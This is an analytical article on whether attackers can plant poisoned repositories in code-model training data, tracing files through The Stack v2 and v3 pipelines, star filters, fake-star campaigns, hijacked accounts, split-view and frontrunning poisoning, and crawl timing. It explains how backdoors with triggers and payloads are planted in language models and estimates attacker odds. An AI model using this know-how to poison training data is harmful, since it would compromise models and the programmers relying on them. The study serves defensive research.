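# Can attackers get poisoned repositories into the training data of code language models?

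## How public code reaches a model's training data

A code language model is a neural network that writes and completes computer programs. Programmers use these models through suggestions in their editors and, increasingly, through agents that take on whole programming tasks. The models need a great many examples to learn from, so developers train them on hundreds of millions of source files copied from public sites, mainly GitHub. Because anyone can open a GitHub account and publish code, an attacker could publish files written to teach a future model harmful behavior. Researchers call this technique data poisoning.

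Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) showed in *You Autocomplete Me* that a few specially crafted files in the training corpus could make the code completion models of that time suggest insecure options. Whether files like these would get into a corpus on their own depends on how developers turn public repositories into training data.

### Repositories, training and backdoors

A repository is a project's folder of files together with the record of changes to them. Each saved change is a commit. A commit records the state of all the files at one moment, so its identifier can be used to recover that exact version of the project. Work can run along several parallel lines, called branches, and visitors see the default branch first. A fork is a copy of a repository under another account. A star is a bookmark that any GitHub user can give to any repository, and developers often treat the number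 of stars as a sign of popularity or quality. A licence sets out what other people may do with the code. Permissive licences allow almost any reuse, usually if credit is given, while copyleft licences require derived works to carry the same terms.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a broad scraped corpus, which adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Fine-tuning later trains the model on a much smaller dataset. Some developers now add a stage between the two, and public repositories can appear again in its data. For instance, the recipe in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) takes its repository data from the pretraining corpus of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models.

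A poisoned file is one that an attacker plants so that a model trained on it learns a behaviour the attacker has chosen. Often that behaviour is a backdoor, which appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. The output the attacker wants is called the payload. Suppose someone publishes many small programs that write dates with the month first if they mention a certain made-up calendar library, and with the day first if they don't. A model trained on enough of them might write month-first dates when the input contains the library's name and behave normally the rest of the time. The library's name is the trigger and the month-first date is the payload. A real attacker would want a more harmful payload, such as a call to an insecure function.

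Researchers measure the amount of poisoned data in two ways. The poison count is the number of poisoned files or documents that the model trains on, and the poison rate is their share of the training data, by files or by tokens. They measure the effect by the attack success rate, the share of triggered test prompts on which the model produces the payload. The attack success rate means little without the number of samples per prompt, because each extra sample gives the model another chance to produce the payload.

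### Building The Stack v2

Most builders of code corpora follow roughly the same steps. *UltraData-Code* (2026) lists the shared ones as language identification, screening by licence and metadata, removal of generated or sensitive content, and near-deduplication, which removes files that are almost identical to another file. BigCode followed such a process to build The Stack v2, the corpus used to train the StarCoder2 models of 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters. BigCode is an open research collaboration stewarded by the software company ServiceNow and by Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps in enough detail to trace a file through them.

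BigCode first collected repositories from Software Heritage instead of crawling GitHub. Software Heritage is a non-profit archive that periodically visits public repositories and stores their contents. The team extracted every GitHub repository from the archive's 6 September 2023 edition, with no minimum number of stars. According to BigCode's *the-stack-v2*, the dataset's public page, the collection came to 104.2 million repositories and 3.28 billion unique files, or 67.5 terabytes of text.

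The next step is the snapshot, a copy of repositories as they stood on one date. The Stack v2 actually mixes dates, because the team took each repository from Software Heritage's most recent visit, which could have been some time before September 2023. The team kept only the latest commit on the main branch, which excluded code on side branches and any file the owner had deleted by the time of the visit. It also merged repositories with identical contents and skipped very large files.

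The team found no repository-level licence information for 96.93% of the repositories, so it ran a scanner over files likely to contain or mention a licence and applied the result to everything under the same path. It then kept permissively licensed files, removed commercial and copyleft code, and also kept files with no licence, which the first version of The Stack had left out. These rules are meant to respect the rights and wishes of people who write code, not to provide security. An attacker chooses the licence for their own file and has no reason to pick one that would exclude it.

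Near-deduplication then kept one file from each group of near-identical files, which cut the corpus from 67.5 to 32.1 terabytes. This left 784.3 million files in the 32 popular languages that Lozhkov and colleagues tabulate.

The next step was quality filtering, which uses rules or classifiers to drop files judged malformed, uninformative or badly written. The StarCoder2 rules look for very long lines, marks of automatic generation, too few letters and large blocks of encoded data, but they do not test whether the code is correct. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that 93.6% of samples from a service that generates deliberately flawed code passed these rules, compared with 95.0% of ordinary GitHub code. Fifteen volunteers also reviewed about 1,000 file extensions and excluded 130, but they were judging types of file, and nobody could have read every file.

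The team also replaced personal information such as names and passwords, removed files containing answers to the tests it would later use to score the models, and ran an antivirus scan. It removed another 1,561 repositories at the request of 91 users and organisations.

In the last step, mixing and sampling, developers decide how much of each kind of material the model trains on. BigCode cut Java and JavaScript to about 200 gigabytes each and HTML to about 100 so that a few languages would not dominate. The file count for the 32 languages fell from 784.3 million to 528.4 million between near-deduplication and the final training set. Java, JavaScript, HTML and CSS account for about 94% of that drop, so most of it does not reflect severe filtering. Python fell only from 56.9 million to 56.2 million files.

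| Point in the process | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Collected from Software Heritage | 104.2 million repositories; 3.28 billion unique files; 67.5 TB | BigCode |
| After near-deduplication | 32.1 TB | BigCode |
| After near-deduplication, 32 popular languages | 784.3 million files | Lozhkov and colleagues |
| Training set for the 15-billion-parameter model, same 32 languages | 528.4 million files | Lozhkov and colleagues |
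| Repository code in that training set, all languages | 775 billion tokens | Lozhkov and colleagues |
| The same with all other sources added | 913 billion tokens | Lozhkov and colleagues |

The other sources include GitHub issues (discussion threads about bugs and plans), pull requests (proposed changes with their reviews), notebooks, documentation, Wikipedia and scientific papers. Repository code still makes up about 85% of the tokens. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a broader corpus of about 10.6 trillion tokens that combines repository files with general web text, mathematics, and code generated by other models. The same poisoned files would make up a smaller share of such a mixture than of a pure code corpus.

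BigCode trained its two smaller models on only 17 widely used programming languages, plus documentation and configuration formats, so a poisoned file in a rarer language could reach only the 15-billion-parameter model. That model trained on 4.1 trillion tokens from a corpus of 913 billion, or about four and a half passes through the data. It would therefore train four or five times on any poisoned file left in the corpus, even though a count of poisoned files would include that file only once.

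Each step has a survival rate, the share of the files entering it that remain afterwards. Multiplied together, the survival rates give the inclusion probability, the chance that a published poisoned file ends up in the final training set:

inclusion probability = P(collected) × P(passes licence selection) × P(survives deduplication) × P(passes the filters) × P(survives sampling)

Each factor has to describe files that passed the earlier steps and resemble the attacker's, but the averages above describe ordinary code. An attacker who publishes hundreds of near-identical files, for example, loses a much larger share of them to deduplication than the average programmer does. If 100 poisoned files were among the 528.4 million, they would make up roughly 0.00002% of the files.

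### Newer and larger corpora

In 2026 Hugging Face released The Stack v3, a larger open collection than The Stack v2. Its team crawled GitHub directly instead of using Software Heritage's copies, and finished on 7 August 2025. As with The Stack v2, the crawler took only the latest commit on each repository's default branch. Hugging Face's page for the full corpus, *The Stack v3*, lists 224 million repositories and 43.9 billion file entries. Of those entries, 28.3 billion have no content, mostly because the file was binary, the file was too large, or the software could not identify its language.

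The training subset contains 15.9 terabytes of code from 173 million repositories, about 4.9 trillion tokens in 713 languages. So roughly three out of four repositories in the crawl contributed at least one file that passed every step. The subset has roughly six to nine times as many tokens as the previous version's training set, which Hugging Face puts at about 550 billion tokens and Lozhkov and colleagues put at 775 billion.

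Developers also reuse each other's datasets. *Common Corpus* (2025) takes its 283 billion tokens of code from the first two versions of The Stack. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) combines its own GitHub crawl with about 220 billion tokens of real code from a dataset that NVIDIA had already cleaned. A poisoned file that gets through the filters of one public corpus can therefore reach models whose developers never visited the repository. Each new team may add its own filters, however, as the daVinci-LLM team did by removing duplicates between its two collections.

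### Why open corpora stand in for closed ones

Leading laboratories do not publish their pipelines. Lozhkov and colleagues observed in 2024 that the makers of GPT-4 and Gemini disclosed no development details, and that the makers of Code Llama, Mistral and DeepSeekCoder had released weights but not training data. Two years later, Hugging Face still describes most code models as trained on data that outsiders cannot see. Researchers who need to know what a model was trained on therefore use models whose training data is public. *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025), a study of how much training text an outsider can extract from a model, used StarCoder2 for this reason.

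The Stack v2 is a reasonable stand-in for a commercial laboratory's pipeline in the early steps, since any laboratory that trains on public code must also choose repositories and copy them at some point, and has good reason to remove duplicates. It is a much weaker stand-in for the filters, because a closed laboratory may apply stricter thresholds, or have a model grade or rewrite every file, and outsiders cannot tell. A survival rate measured on The Stack v2 is therefore only an informed guess at the rate for a commercial model.

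### The attacker

Throughout, the attacker is someone who can publish public repositories or alter existing ones, and can read published papers, but has no access to the developer's pipeline. They can't watch a particular training run, learn in advance which of their files will be kept, or add a file to the dataset directly. Schuster and colleagues study a similar attacker, who adds files to open-source repositories and has no other access to training. Their attacker doesn't need to know the model's exact architecture, and can't access the model or its inputs once programmers are using it. Because the attacker can't type into the victim's editor, the trigger has to be something programmers will write themselves during normal work. Schuster and colleagues used places in a program where the programmer must make a security decision.

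Public code contains many accidental bugs, and models learn some of them. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) studies this by comparing models' preference for buggy or corrected versions of the same Java statement with what The Stack v2 contains. This is a different problem from poisoning, because no attacker planted the bugs or chose a trigger for them. However, any planted flaw has to stand out against these accidental ones.

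Tampering with a model's weights is a more powerful attack than poisoning its training data. Schuster and colleagues use the term model poisoning for attacks in which someone inside the supply chain alters the finished network directly. That person might work at a firm that hosts or trains the model. The attack doesn't depend on crawl dates or filters, so the inclusion probability doesn't affect it.

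Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) show in *Trojan Horse* that malicious repositories can also harm a coding agent that opens them while working on a task. That attack works through what the agent reads during the task, so the model doesn't need to have been trained on the repositories.

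## Which repositories are collected, and whether stars keep poison out

An attacker who publishes a poisoned file still depends on the model's developer to collect the repository that holds it. Developers have mostly chosen repositories by popularity, licence, or both. To select by popularity, they usually keep only repositories with at least a set number of GitHub stars. A 100-star filter would exclude a new repository with no stars, however many files it contains.

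### Who uses star filters

Star filters were common when code corpora were smaller. In 2020, Schuster and colleagues wrote that developers typically trained code completion models on popular repositories, as ranked by stars. The threshold was fairly low even then, since 600 stars could put a Python repository in the top 5,000. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code* (Xu, Alon and colleagues, 2022) required at least 50 stars for repositories in the training corpus for its PolyCoder model. Poisoning researchers have used similarly filtered repositories. *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used Python repositories with at least 100 stars for its CodeBreaker attack.

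The largest open corpora don't seem to require a minimum number of stars. BigCode set no minimum for The Stack v2, and The Stack v3 is probably too big to have had even a low one. Its training subset draws on 173 million repositories, which would need 865 million stars between them to have five each. He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, counted 326 million stars given between July 2019 and December 2024. Stars given outside that period would add to the total, but probably not enough to close the gap, especially as popular projects hold thousands each.

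### The SantaCoder experiment

Developers had a reason unrelated to security to drop star filters. In *SantaCoder*, Ben Allal, Li and colleagues (2023) from the BigCode project tested whether code from starred repositories makes a better model. They trained models of 1.1 billion parameters on the Python, Java and JavaScript files in the first version of The Stack. They trained one model only on files from repositories with five or more stars, and others on data filtered differently, for example with stricter near-deduplication. They scored the models on MultiPL-E, a benchmark that gives a model the description of a function and runs tests on the code it writes.

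The star filter made performance significantly worse, though the team had expected it to help. Stricter near-deduplication improved performance. The star-filter result comes from one small model size, one threshold and three languages, so a different threshold might affect a much larger model differently. However, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) also found in *OpenCoder* that a five-star filter worsened performance in models of 1.5 billion parameters. They suggested that the filter had made the data less varied.

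The later datasets, The Stack v2 and The Stack v3, are consistent with this conclusion. Stars can still matter when a pipeline chooses which of several duplicates to keep.

| Corpus or experiment | Year | Minimum stars per repository |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5,000 Python repositories, as described by Schuster and colleagues | 2020 | About 600 |
| PolyCoder corpus | 2022 | 50 |
| CodeBreaker's repository pool | 2024 | 100 |
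| SantaCoder, star-filtered test model | 2023 | 5 |
| OpenCoder, star-filtered test model | 2024 | 5 |
| The Stack v2 | 2024 | None |
| The Stack v3 | 2026 | None, judging by its size |

A closed laboratory could still use a star filter if it cared more about security than about variety.

### Licence selection

Licence rules are a weaker barrier than stars because an attacker can meet them without anyone else's cooperation. A repository that the attacker creates is therefore almost certain to pass licence selection.

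The licence rule has more effect on repositories that the attacker takes over. Those already have a licence, and if it is copyleft, a pipeline like BigCode's would drop all the project's code, including anything the attacker had added. This protection is accidental, and it doesn't cover the many popular projects with permissive licences.

### Fake stars on GitHub

A star filter is an unreliable security barrier because repositories can get stars without the approval of real programmers. Schuster and colleagues pointed out that one person with many accounts can inflate the count. Stars do carry some information, but they mainly measure attention. *What's in a GitHub Star?* (2018) surveyed developers, and three out of four said they considered the number of stars before using or contributing to a project. The study also found that stars had a moderate correlation with the number of contributors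 but only a low one with the number of commits.

Hao He and colleagues measured how often this happens. They built a tool called StarScout and ran it on GHArchive, a public record of GitHub activity. The tool looks for accounts that star one repository, do almost nothing else, and then go quiet. It also looks for groups of accounts that repeatedly star the same repositories at about the same time. A group must have at least 50 accounts and cover at least ten repositories, each starred by at least 25 of the accounts within 30 days. Facebook had used the same group-detection algorithm to find fake likes.

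For July 2019 to December 2024, StarScout flagged 6.0 million suspected fake stars in 26,254 repositories. Some of those repositories were probably uninvolved, because fake accounts seem to star well-known projects to look normal. The team therefore kept only repositories where suspected fake stars made up more than a tenth of the total and, in at least one month, numbered more than 50 and exceeded the real ones. This left 18,617 repositories and about 301,000 accounts.

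Fake stars never made up more than about 1% of the stars given in a month, but they were much more common among repositories that had suddenly become popular. In July 2024, the worst month, 3,499 repositories had a suspected fake star campaign, which was 16.66% of the repositories that received at least 50 stars that month. Many of the new repositories checked by a star filter at that time would have had inflated star counts.

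These are suspected fakes, since nobody outside GitHub can check who is behind an account. He et al. tested StarScout against a malware campaign that other researchers had already exposed, and it found 688 of the campaign's 847 repositories, or 81%. By January 2025, 90.42% of the repositories with suspected campaigns were gone from GitHub, compared with 5.03% of a random sample of repositories with at least 50 stars.

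Most of the boosted repositories were active only briefly. In 83.9% of them, fewer than ten days separated the first recorded event from the last. (A repository can stay online after its last event, so this isn't quite the same as how long the files were available.)

The 90% removal rate is a poor guide to whether poisoned code would stay up long enough for a crawler to collect it, because malware probably explains most of the removals. The names of the deleted repositories suggest pirated software, game cheats and cryptocurrency bots, which He and colleagues take to be mostly disguises for malware. Among the repositories that were still online, roughly 30% were spam or phishing, and most of the others were things like AI projects, blockchain software, tools and tutorials. A repository of poisoned but ordinary-looking code is more like the repositories that stayed online than like a fake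 Photoshop download.

GitHub's response to known malware has also been uneven. He et al. found malicious repositories that were still accessible after losing all their stars. They reported 130 phishing repositories, all of which were gone by August 2025. *I discovered a large-scale malware distribution campaign on GitHub* describes a wait of about six weeks for GitHub to remove the repositories its author had reported. Nobody has measured whether, or how quickly, GitHub would remove a repository whose only fault was subtly insecure code.

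### Can a developer discount fake stars?

A developer who wanted to keep a star filter could try to ignore fake stars. Hao He and colleagues recommend that GitHub give more weight to stars from active users or hide stars from suspicious accounts. In 2018, *What's in a GitHub Star?* advised researchers to check whether a project's stars were bunched in a short period. Developers wouldn't have to wait for GitHub to act, because GHArchive is public and He and colleagues have released StarScout's code.

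This is a good but limited reply, and it suits a corpus builder better than GitHub, which has to worry about false accusations. Even if StarScout were 99% precise, its list of 18,617 repositories would include about 180 innocent ones, and He and colleagues say that its evidence alone can't justify taking a repository down. A corpus builder accuses nobody by leaving a repository out, and dropping the whole list would remove very little data, given that GHArchive covers 331 million repositories.

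But StarScout missed about a fifth of the repositories in the one campaign used to test it. It also ignores repositories with fewer than 50 suspected fake stars, so it does little to protect a filter set at five stars. Fraudsters also adapt, and He et al. cite earlier work in which sellers of Facebook likes got past similar detectors by imitating real users more closely. Many of the accounts that StarScout caught starring in groups had been active for about as long as ordinary ones, so a rule against new accounts would miss them.

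### Established repositories and stolen accounts

None of this helps if the stars are real, as when an attacker steals a programmer's GitHub credentials and changes a project that already has a history and a following. In 2026 several groups did this on a large scale, although they wanted passwords and money and showed no interest in training data.

The PolinRider campaign is one of the best documented. *North Korea-Linked PolinRider Poisons Over 7,600 GitHub Repositories to Spread Malware* (The Hacker News, 2026) attributes it to hackers linked to North Korea. "Poisons" in the headline refers to malware in the repositories, not to training data. *PolinRider Has Poisoned 7,600 GitHub Repos, and Ethereum Steers It* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) gives the exact figures as 7,609 repositories owned by 2,330 accounts, and credits them to the security company Apiiro.

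OpenSourceMalware, which discovered the campaign, had confirmed 675 repositories by 8 March 2026, 1,951 by 11 April, and 4,367 by 9 July, according to its report *PolinRider Confirmed Footprint Grows 6.5x Since March*. The July total covered 2,152 owners. Apiiro's later figure has 74% more repositories but only 8% more owners. That could mean that the malware spread further within accounts it had already reached, or that the two organisations count differently, so the two totals can't safely be read as one growth curve. A third company, SafeDep, identified a newer form of the malware in 375 repositories belonging to 260 accounts, as The Hacker News reports.

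OpenSourceMalware's *polinrider caused dozens of npm and go compromises* explains that the attack begins when a developer runs something infected, such as a fake take-home test for a job. The malware then steals the developer's credentials and uses them to push malicious code into any project the developer can change. ThreatRoundup adds that the malware rewrites the developer's existing commits but keeps the original author, message and date, so the altered file looks like old work by its usual author.

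When an attacker alters a file in an existing project, the project keeps nearly everything a collector might use to judge it, including its age, owner, licence and stars. A collector that takes the latest commit, as BigCode and Hugging Face did, would copy the altered file if it was still there.

Most of PolinRider's victims might still have failed a star filter. Of the 2,417 repositories that OpenSourceMalware found in its July search, 2,260 belonged to personal accounts, and *What's in a GitHub Star?* found that repositories owned by individuals have fewer stars than those owned by organisations. OpenSourceMalware doesn't report the victims' star counts. It says the attackers also targeted projects with more than a million stars in total, including Rails and Microsoft's VS Code, by submitting malicious pull requests, which change nothing in the main project unless a maintainer accepts them.

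Other campaigns in 2026 did reach code owned by well-known organisations:

- In October, attackers used two developers' accounts to add a credential-stealing file to every project those developers could change. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Supply Chain Attack Compromises Tens of Thousands of GitHub Repos* reports that these included a repository owned by Uber and some projects that had been inactive for a decade. The file was still on the default branch of the repositories that researchers examined the next day.
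- In November, attackers used 4,837 stolen accounts to test their access to 61,764 repositories. According to Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026), 10,431 of the test pull requests went to repositories that the account didn't own. The attackers reversed their malicious changes within a minute, so a crawler would almost never have copied them.
- Since March, an attacker has put identical malware into hundreds of Python repositories through hijacked accounts, as Sharma (2026), in *ForceMemo*, reported for the security company StepSecurity.

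These cases are limited evidence about poisoning because the attackers had other aims. SC Media's *North Korean PolinRider supply chain attack targets 108 unique repos* quotes a security researcher who says PolinRider aims to steal developer secrets, cloud tokens and cryptocurrency wallets. Its malware has to run on somebody's computer, so the attackers hid it in configuration files that programmers rarely read. Someone trying to influence a model would want normal-looking code that a crawler will copy before the owner removes it. The campaigns show that attackers can get write access to thousands of real repositories, but not that anyone has used such access to train a backdoor into a model, or that files altered for that purpose would last long enough to be collected.

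An attacker might also not need stolen accounts. Apiiro's researchers described FakeGit, a network of at least 17,610 repositories that offer malware downloads. IT-Administrator's *Über 17.600 GitHub-Repositories verbreiten Malware* reports that more than 15,000 accounts were behind it, of which only about 700 appeared to be hijacked. In October 2026, FakeGit's operators changed almost 14,000 of the repositories within 34 hours. In a sample of 441 updated repositories, 97% of the changes affected only the README, the page that introduces a project, so FakeGit put little new code on GitHub. But it suggests that one group can run thousands of repositories at once, which is all an attacker needs to get poisoned repositories into a corpus that has no star filter.

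### What a star filter costs each side

Without a star filter, an attacker's repository doesn't need to be popular. Whether its files enter the training data depends on the crawl date and the later processing steps.

To pass a star filter, an attacker has to fake stars, steal an account, or write something people like. The number of stars needed depends on the number of repositories, because the filter checks each repository once and admits all of its files. With a 100-star minimum, placing 100 poisoned files in 100 new repositories would take 10,000 stars, and a set of accounts that starred all of those repositories within a few weeks would fit the pattern that StarScout looks for. Placing the files in a single repository would take only 100 stars, but one deletion would then remove them all. Fake stars also do little to attract real ones. He et al. found that a 1% increase in fake stars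 went with only about 0.07% more real stars the following month, and with slightly fewer in the long run.

A star filter therefore stops the cheapest attack, in which someone uploads files to new repositories and waits for them to be collected. It is much less effective against an attacker with some money or a few stolen passwords.

Filtering by stars discards most repositories. GHArchive's record contains 326 million stars and 331 million repositories, so at most 65 million repositories, or about one in five, could have received five stars each. At most 3.3 million could have received 100, so a 100-star filter would discard at least 99% of repositories. The real numbers of repositories passing these filters must be far lower, because stars are concentrated on popular projects. In the SantaCoder and OpenCoder experiments, even a five-star filter made the models worse at writing code.

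## Crawl dates, snapshots and how long poison must stay online

A crawler copies the files that are online when it visits, so its snapshot can't include a poisoned file that an attacker publishes later or that GitHub has already removed. Deleting the repository after the crawl doesn't affect the copy, because developers train on the stored data and don't normally check whether each file is still on GitHub.

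Deleted code stays in a corpus until someone removes it. According to BigCode's *The Stack*, the public page for the first version of the dataset, release 1.3 dropped repositories whose owners had opted out before 29 July 2026 and repositories from accounts no longer on GitHub. This release would remove an attacker's files if their account had disappeared, but it came almost four years after the dataset was first published. People who already have a copy must replace it themselves. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for The Stack* requires them to agree to move to the newest usable version, and the maintainers email them when it changes. Removing files from the dataset does not affect models already trained on them.

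Some datasets contain commits instead of a single copy of each repository, so quickly reverting poisoned code may not keep it out of them. *OctoPack* (2023) contrasts The Stack, which holds files from one fixed point in time, with its own dataset, CommitPack, in which the same file can appear once for every change. If an attacker adds poisoned code to a project and the owner reverts it the next day, a snapshot taken later that week would contain only the clean file. The project's history would still contain the poisoned commit unless the owner also rewrote the history.

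### From snapshot to model

The delay between collecting code and releasing a model has usually been several months. Weights & Biases' *The Stack* dates the first release of The Stack to 27 October 2022, and Lozhkov and colleagues date SantaCoder, a model trained on it, to December 2022. The larger StarCoder followed on 4 May 2023. *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024) describes a private corpus built from GitHub repositories created before November 2023.

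| Corpus | Snapshot or cut-off | Dataset released | First model | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Stack v1 | Before 27 October 2022 | 27 October 2022 | SantaCoder, December 2022 | At least five weeks |
| The Stack v2 | 6 September 2023 | February 2024 | StarCoder2, February 2024 | Five to six months |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2's corpus | Repositories created before November 2023 | Private | DeepSeek-Coder-V2, June 2024 | Seven to eight months |
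| The Stack v3 | 7 August 2025 | 2026 | Unknown | At least five months to the dataset's release |

A published cut-off date may not be the date the code was collected. *RepoBench* (2023), a code completion benchmark, gives 9 February 2023 as the newest cut-off for The Stack. But BigCode's changelog lists that date as the deadline for opt-out requests for release 1.2, and the code itself was probably older.

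A snapshot can also stay in use for years. *OctoLong* (2026) describes a training mix from August 2026 that includes 61,111 samples directly from The Stack v2 and another 2.8 million from a dataset made by filtering it. A poisoned file in the September 2023 snapshot could therefore have reached a new model almost three years later.

### Changing content after a dataset lists its address

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two attacks that depend on timing. One exploits the way developers share large image datasets. Many of these datasets are only lists of web addresses with a caption for each image, because the images take up too much space or belong to other people. Anyone training on such a dataset has to download the images, perhaps years after someone compiled the list. An attacker who gains control of an address in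 the meantime can put a different image there. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the compiler and the downloader see different content.

The easiest way to gain control is to buy an expired domain name. In the datasets the team checked, between 0.09% and 6.48% of the images were on expired domains, and older datasets generally had more. An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images, for no more than $60 a year, or at least 0.05% of it for $1,000. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, so on the day it came out, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for under $1,000.

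To test whether this was enough, the team replaced images in its own copy of LAION-400M, choosing only images hosted on domains that an attacker could have bought for $1,000 in total. With 1,000 poisoned images per target, or 0.00025% of the dataset, the trained model gave the chosen image the attacker's label in 60% of cases. In a similar test, the attack made a safety filter flag harmless images as pornographic about 90% of the time. The team looked for real attacks of this kind on two of the datasets and found none.

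The proposed defence is a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a file's contents. Changing one character of the file produces a different hash. If the dataset lists a hash beside each address, the downloader can compute the hash of each file they receive and discard any file that doesn't match. This works badly for images because websites often resize or compress them. Of the 3.3 million images in the CC3M dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched the originals. A strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, most of them presumably harmless.

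The same defence loses much less data when applied to code. BigCode published The Stack v2 as a list of Software Heritage identifiers, and *Attributing and Referencing (Research) Software* (2019) explains that the archive computes each identifier from the content itself with a cryptographic hash. Each identifier therefore leads to one exact file in the archive, which remains available even if a programmer later edits the original on GitHub. The Stack v3 avoids the problem of changed files by including their text in the dataset, as described in Hugging Face's *stack-v3-full*.

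The programme committee that reviewed the paper objected that split-view poisoning works only where standard integrity checks are missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the previous decade had lacked them. The objection is a good one for code, because The Stack v2 has these checks built in.

An attacker could still exploit code datasets whose users download missing files themselves. Hugging Face suggests that users of The Stack v3 can use its metadata to find and re-crawl files that the team left out, such as PDFs. A user who fetches the commit recorded in the dataset gets the version that the team saw, but one who downloads the current version might get a different one. Hashes don't protect against a file that was already poisoned when the archive first copied it, which is the main concern with planted repositories.

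### Editing just before a snapshot

Carlini and colleagues' other attack, frontrunning, is for an attacker who can change a page only briefly. Their example is Wikipedia, where editors often reverse vandalism within minutes. Developers train on complete copies of Wikipedia rather than the live site, and copying of the English edition starts on the 1st and 20th of each month. If a malicious edit is present when the copying software reaches an article, it stays in that copy even if an editor reverses it five minutes later.

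The copying takes nearly a day, so the attacker needs to know when the software will reach a particular article. It goes through articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, which makes the time easy to estimate from the previous copy:

predicted time = start of this copy + (time the article was reached last time − start of the last copy)

Most predictions were within about 30 minutes of the team's best estimate of the true time, which was itself uncertain by about half an hour. An attacker could therefore aim to edit within an hour of the copy, and about 32% of reversals take longer than that. The attacker has to balance the risk that an early edit may be reversed before the copy against the risk of editing too late to be included. The team estimated that an attacker who balanced these risks best could poison 6.5% of English articles. Across the other languages it studied, the figure ranged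 from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. The team calculated these figures from public records without making any edits, and it expected edit limits and bans to keep a real attacker well below them.

Frontrunning could affect a code model through Wikipedia. StarCoder2's two larger models trained on a Wikipedia copy dated 20 March 2023, one of the regular snapshot dates. But Wikipedia made up only 6.1 billion of the 913 billion tokens in the largest model's data, and encyclopedia articles are poorly suited to teaching a model insecure code. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) raise a similar objection for general language models in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, since Wikipedia accounts for just 0.067% of the documents in one modern corpus.

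An attacker who owns a GitHub repository doesn't need frontrunning, because no editor will reverse their changes. Frontrunning would be useful mainly with a hijacked project, whose owner may notice the change and undo it. The attacker would then need to know when a crawler was coming, and code crawls have had no public timetable like Wikipedia's. BigCode announced StarCoder2's training run in advance so that programmers could opt out, but it had already chosen the repositories.

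### How Software Heritage schedules its visits

For The Stack v2, the date that mattered for each repository was Software Heritage's last visit. Software Heritage's *swh-scheduler* documentation explains how the archive chooses which repositories to visit. One program lists the repositories on a site and, where possible, records when each last changed. Another visits them and copies their contents.

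The scheduler divides its capacity between several queues. One is for repositories it has never copied, starting with those that have gone longest without a change, so a new repository begins near the back. Another is for repositories that have changed since the last successful visit, ranked by lag, the time between that visit and the latest known change. A project that changes after years of inactivity can therefore move towards the front. A smaller queue covers repositories for which the site gives no date of last change.

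An example in the documentation gives these queues 80%, 15% and 5% of the visits. The default settings in Software Heritage's *swh.scheduler.celery_backend.recurrent_visits module* are 49%, 49% and 2% for several types of repository. Neither set of figures is enough to work out how long a new GitHub repository waits, because that also depends on the length of the queue. An older scheduling system, which the documentation still describes, visited a Git repository at intervals of 12 hours to 64 days. At the longest interval, it could have missed a repository that was online for only a month.

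Software Heritage has a public "save code now" feature that lets users ask it to add a repository or update its copy of one without waiting for the normal schedule. A separate part of the scheduler handles these requests with high priority. The feature helps researchers preserve software before it disappears, but it could also give an attacker some control over when the archive makes its copy.

That control has limits. BigCode used the latest version in the Software Heritage archive, so if a hijacked project's owner removed the poison and the archive crawled the project again before September 2023, the clean version would have replaced the poisoned one. An attacker's own repository that was archived in 2021 and later deleted by GitHub could still have been included, because BigCode's published steps don't include a check that each repository still existed on GitHub. The Stack v3's team crawled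 GitHub directly, so a request to Software Heritage would not have affected that dataset.

### How long malicious repositories stay online

There is little evidence on how quickly GitHub removes malicious repositories. The clearest figure is the wait of about six weeks in the malware campaign mentioned earlier. Hao He's team counted removals, but their counts don't show how long a repository typically stays online, because the fake star campaigns dated as far back as 2019.

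Even six weeks is a long time compared with Wikipedia, where editors reverse half of the bad edits they catch within about five minutes. It is short compared with the gap between large public crawls. Software Heritage's September 2023 edition and the end of The Stack v3's crawl were 701 days apart. If a crawl is equally likely to reach a repository on any day in a period of T days, and the repository is online for L of those days, then:

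P(online when the crawler comes) = L / T

By this estimate, a repository that lasts six weeks has a 42/701, or about 6%, chance of being copied, and one that lasts ten days has about a 1.4% chance. These figures are illustrations, because real crawls don't happen on random days and many companies run their own crawls. If ten developers each crawled once during that period, independently of each other, the six-week repository would have about a 46% chance of being copied by at least one, though the attacker's chance of reaching one particular developer would still be about 6%.

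This calculation favours an attacker whose files don't look like malware. If nobody reports the repository, it can stay online for the whole period, so the attacker can wait for a crawl and has less need to time the upload.

### Fresh code and delayed code

Developers have good reason to want recent code, because libraries change and a model trained on old examples will suggest functions that no longer exist. *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, calls The Stack v3 a much-needed overhaul of a dataset that had gone years without an update. Some experiments deliberately select new repositories. *When to Review* (2026), a study of how to keep training an existing model on new material, took its new code only from repositories created after July 2024. People have had less time to notice and report problems in newer code.

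A developer can give moderators more time by requiring repositories to have a longer history. *Seed-Coder* (2025) took commits only from repositories with at least 100 days of maintenance activity, 100 stars, 10 forks and 100 commits, but did not apply these conditions to its ordinary code files. A 100-day waiting period would stop an attacker whose repositories GitHub always removes within six weeks. It would not stop a repository that nobody reports, and a hijacked project may already have years of activity.

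A cut-off based on a repository's creation date, like the one in DeepSeek-Coder-V2, has a similar weakness. It excludes repositories created after the date, but an attacker can still alter an older one before the crawler copies it. To exclude those changes too, the developer would have to use copies of the files made before the cut-off.

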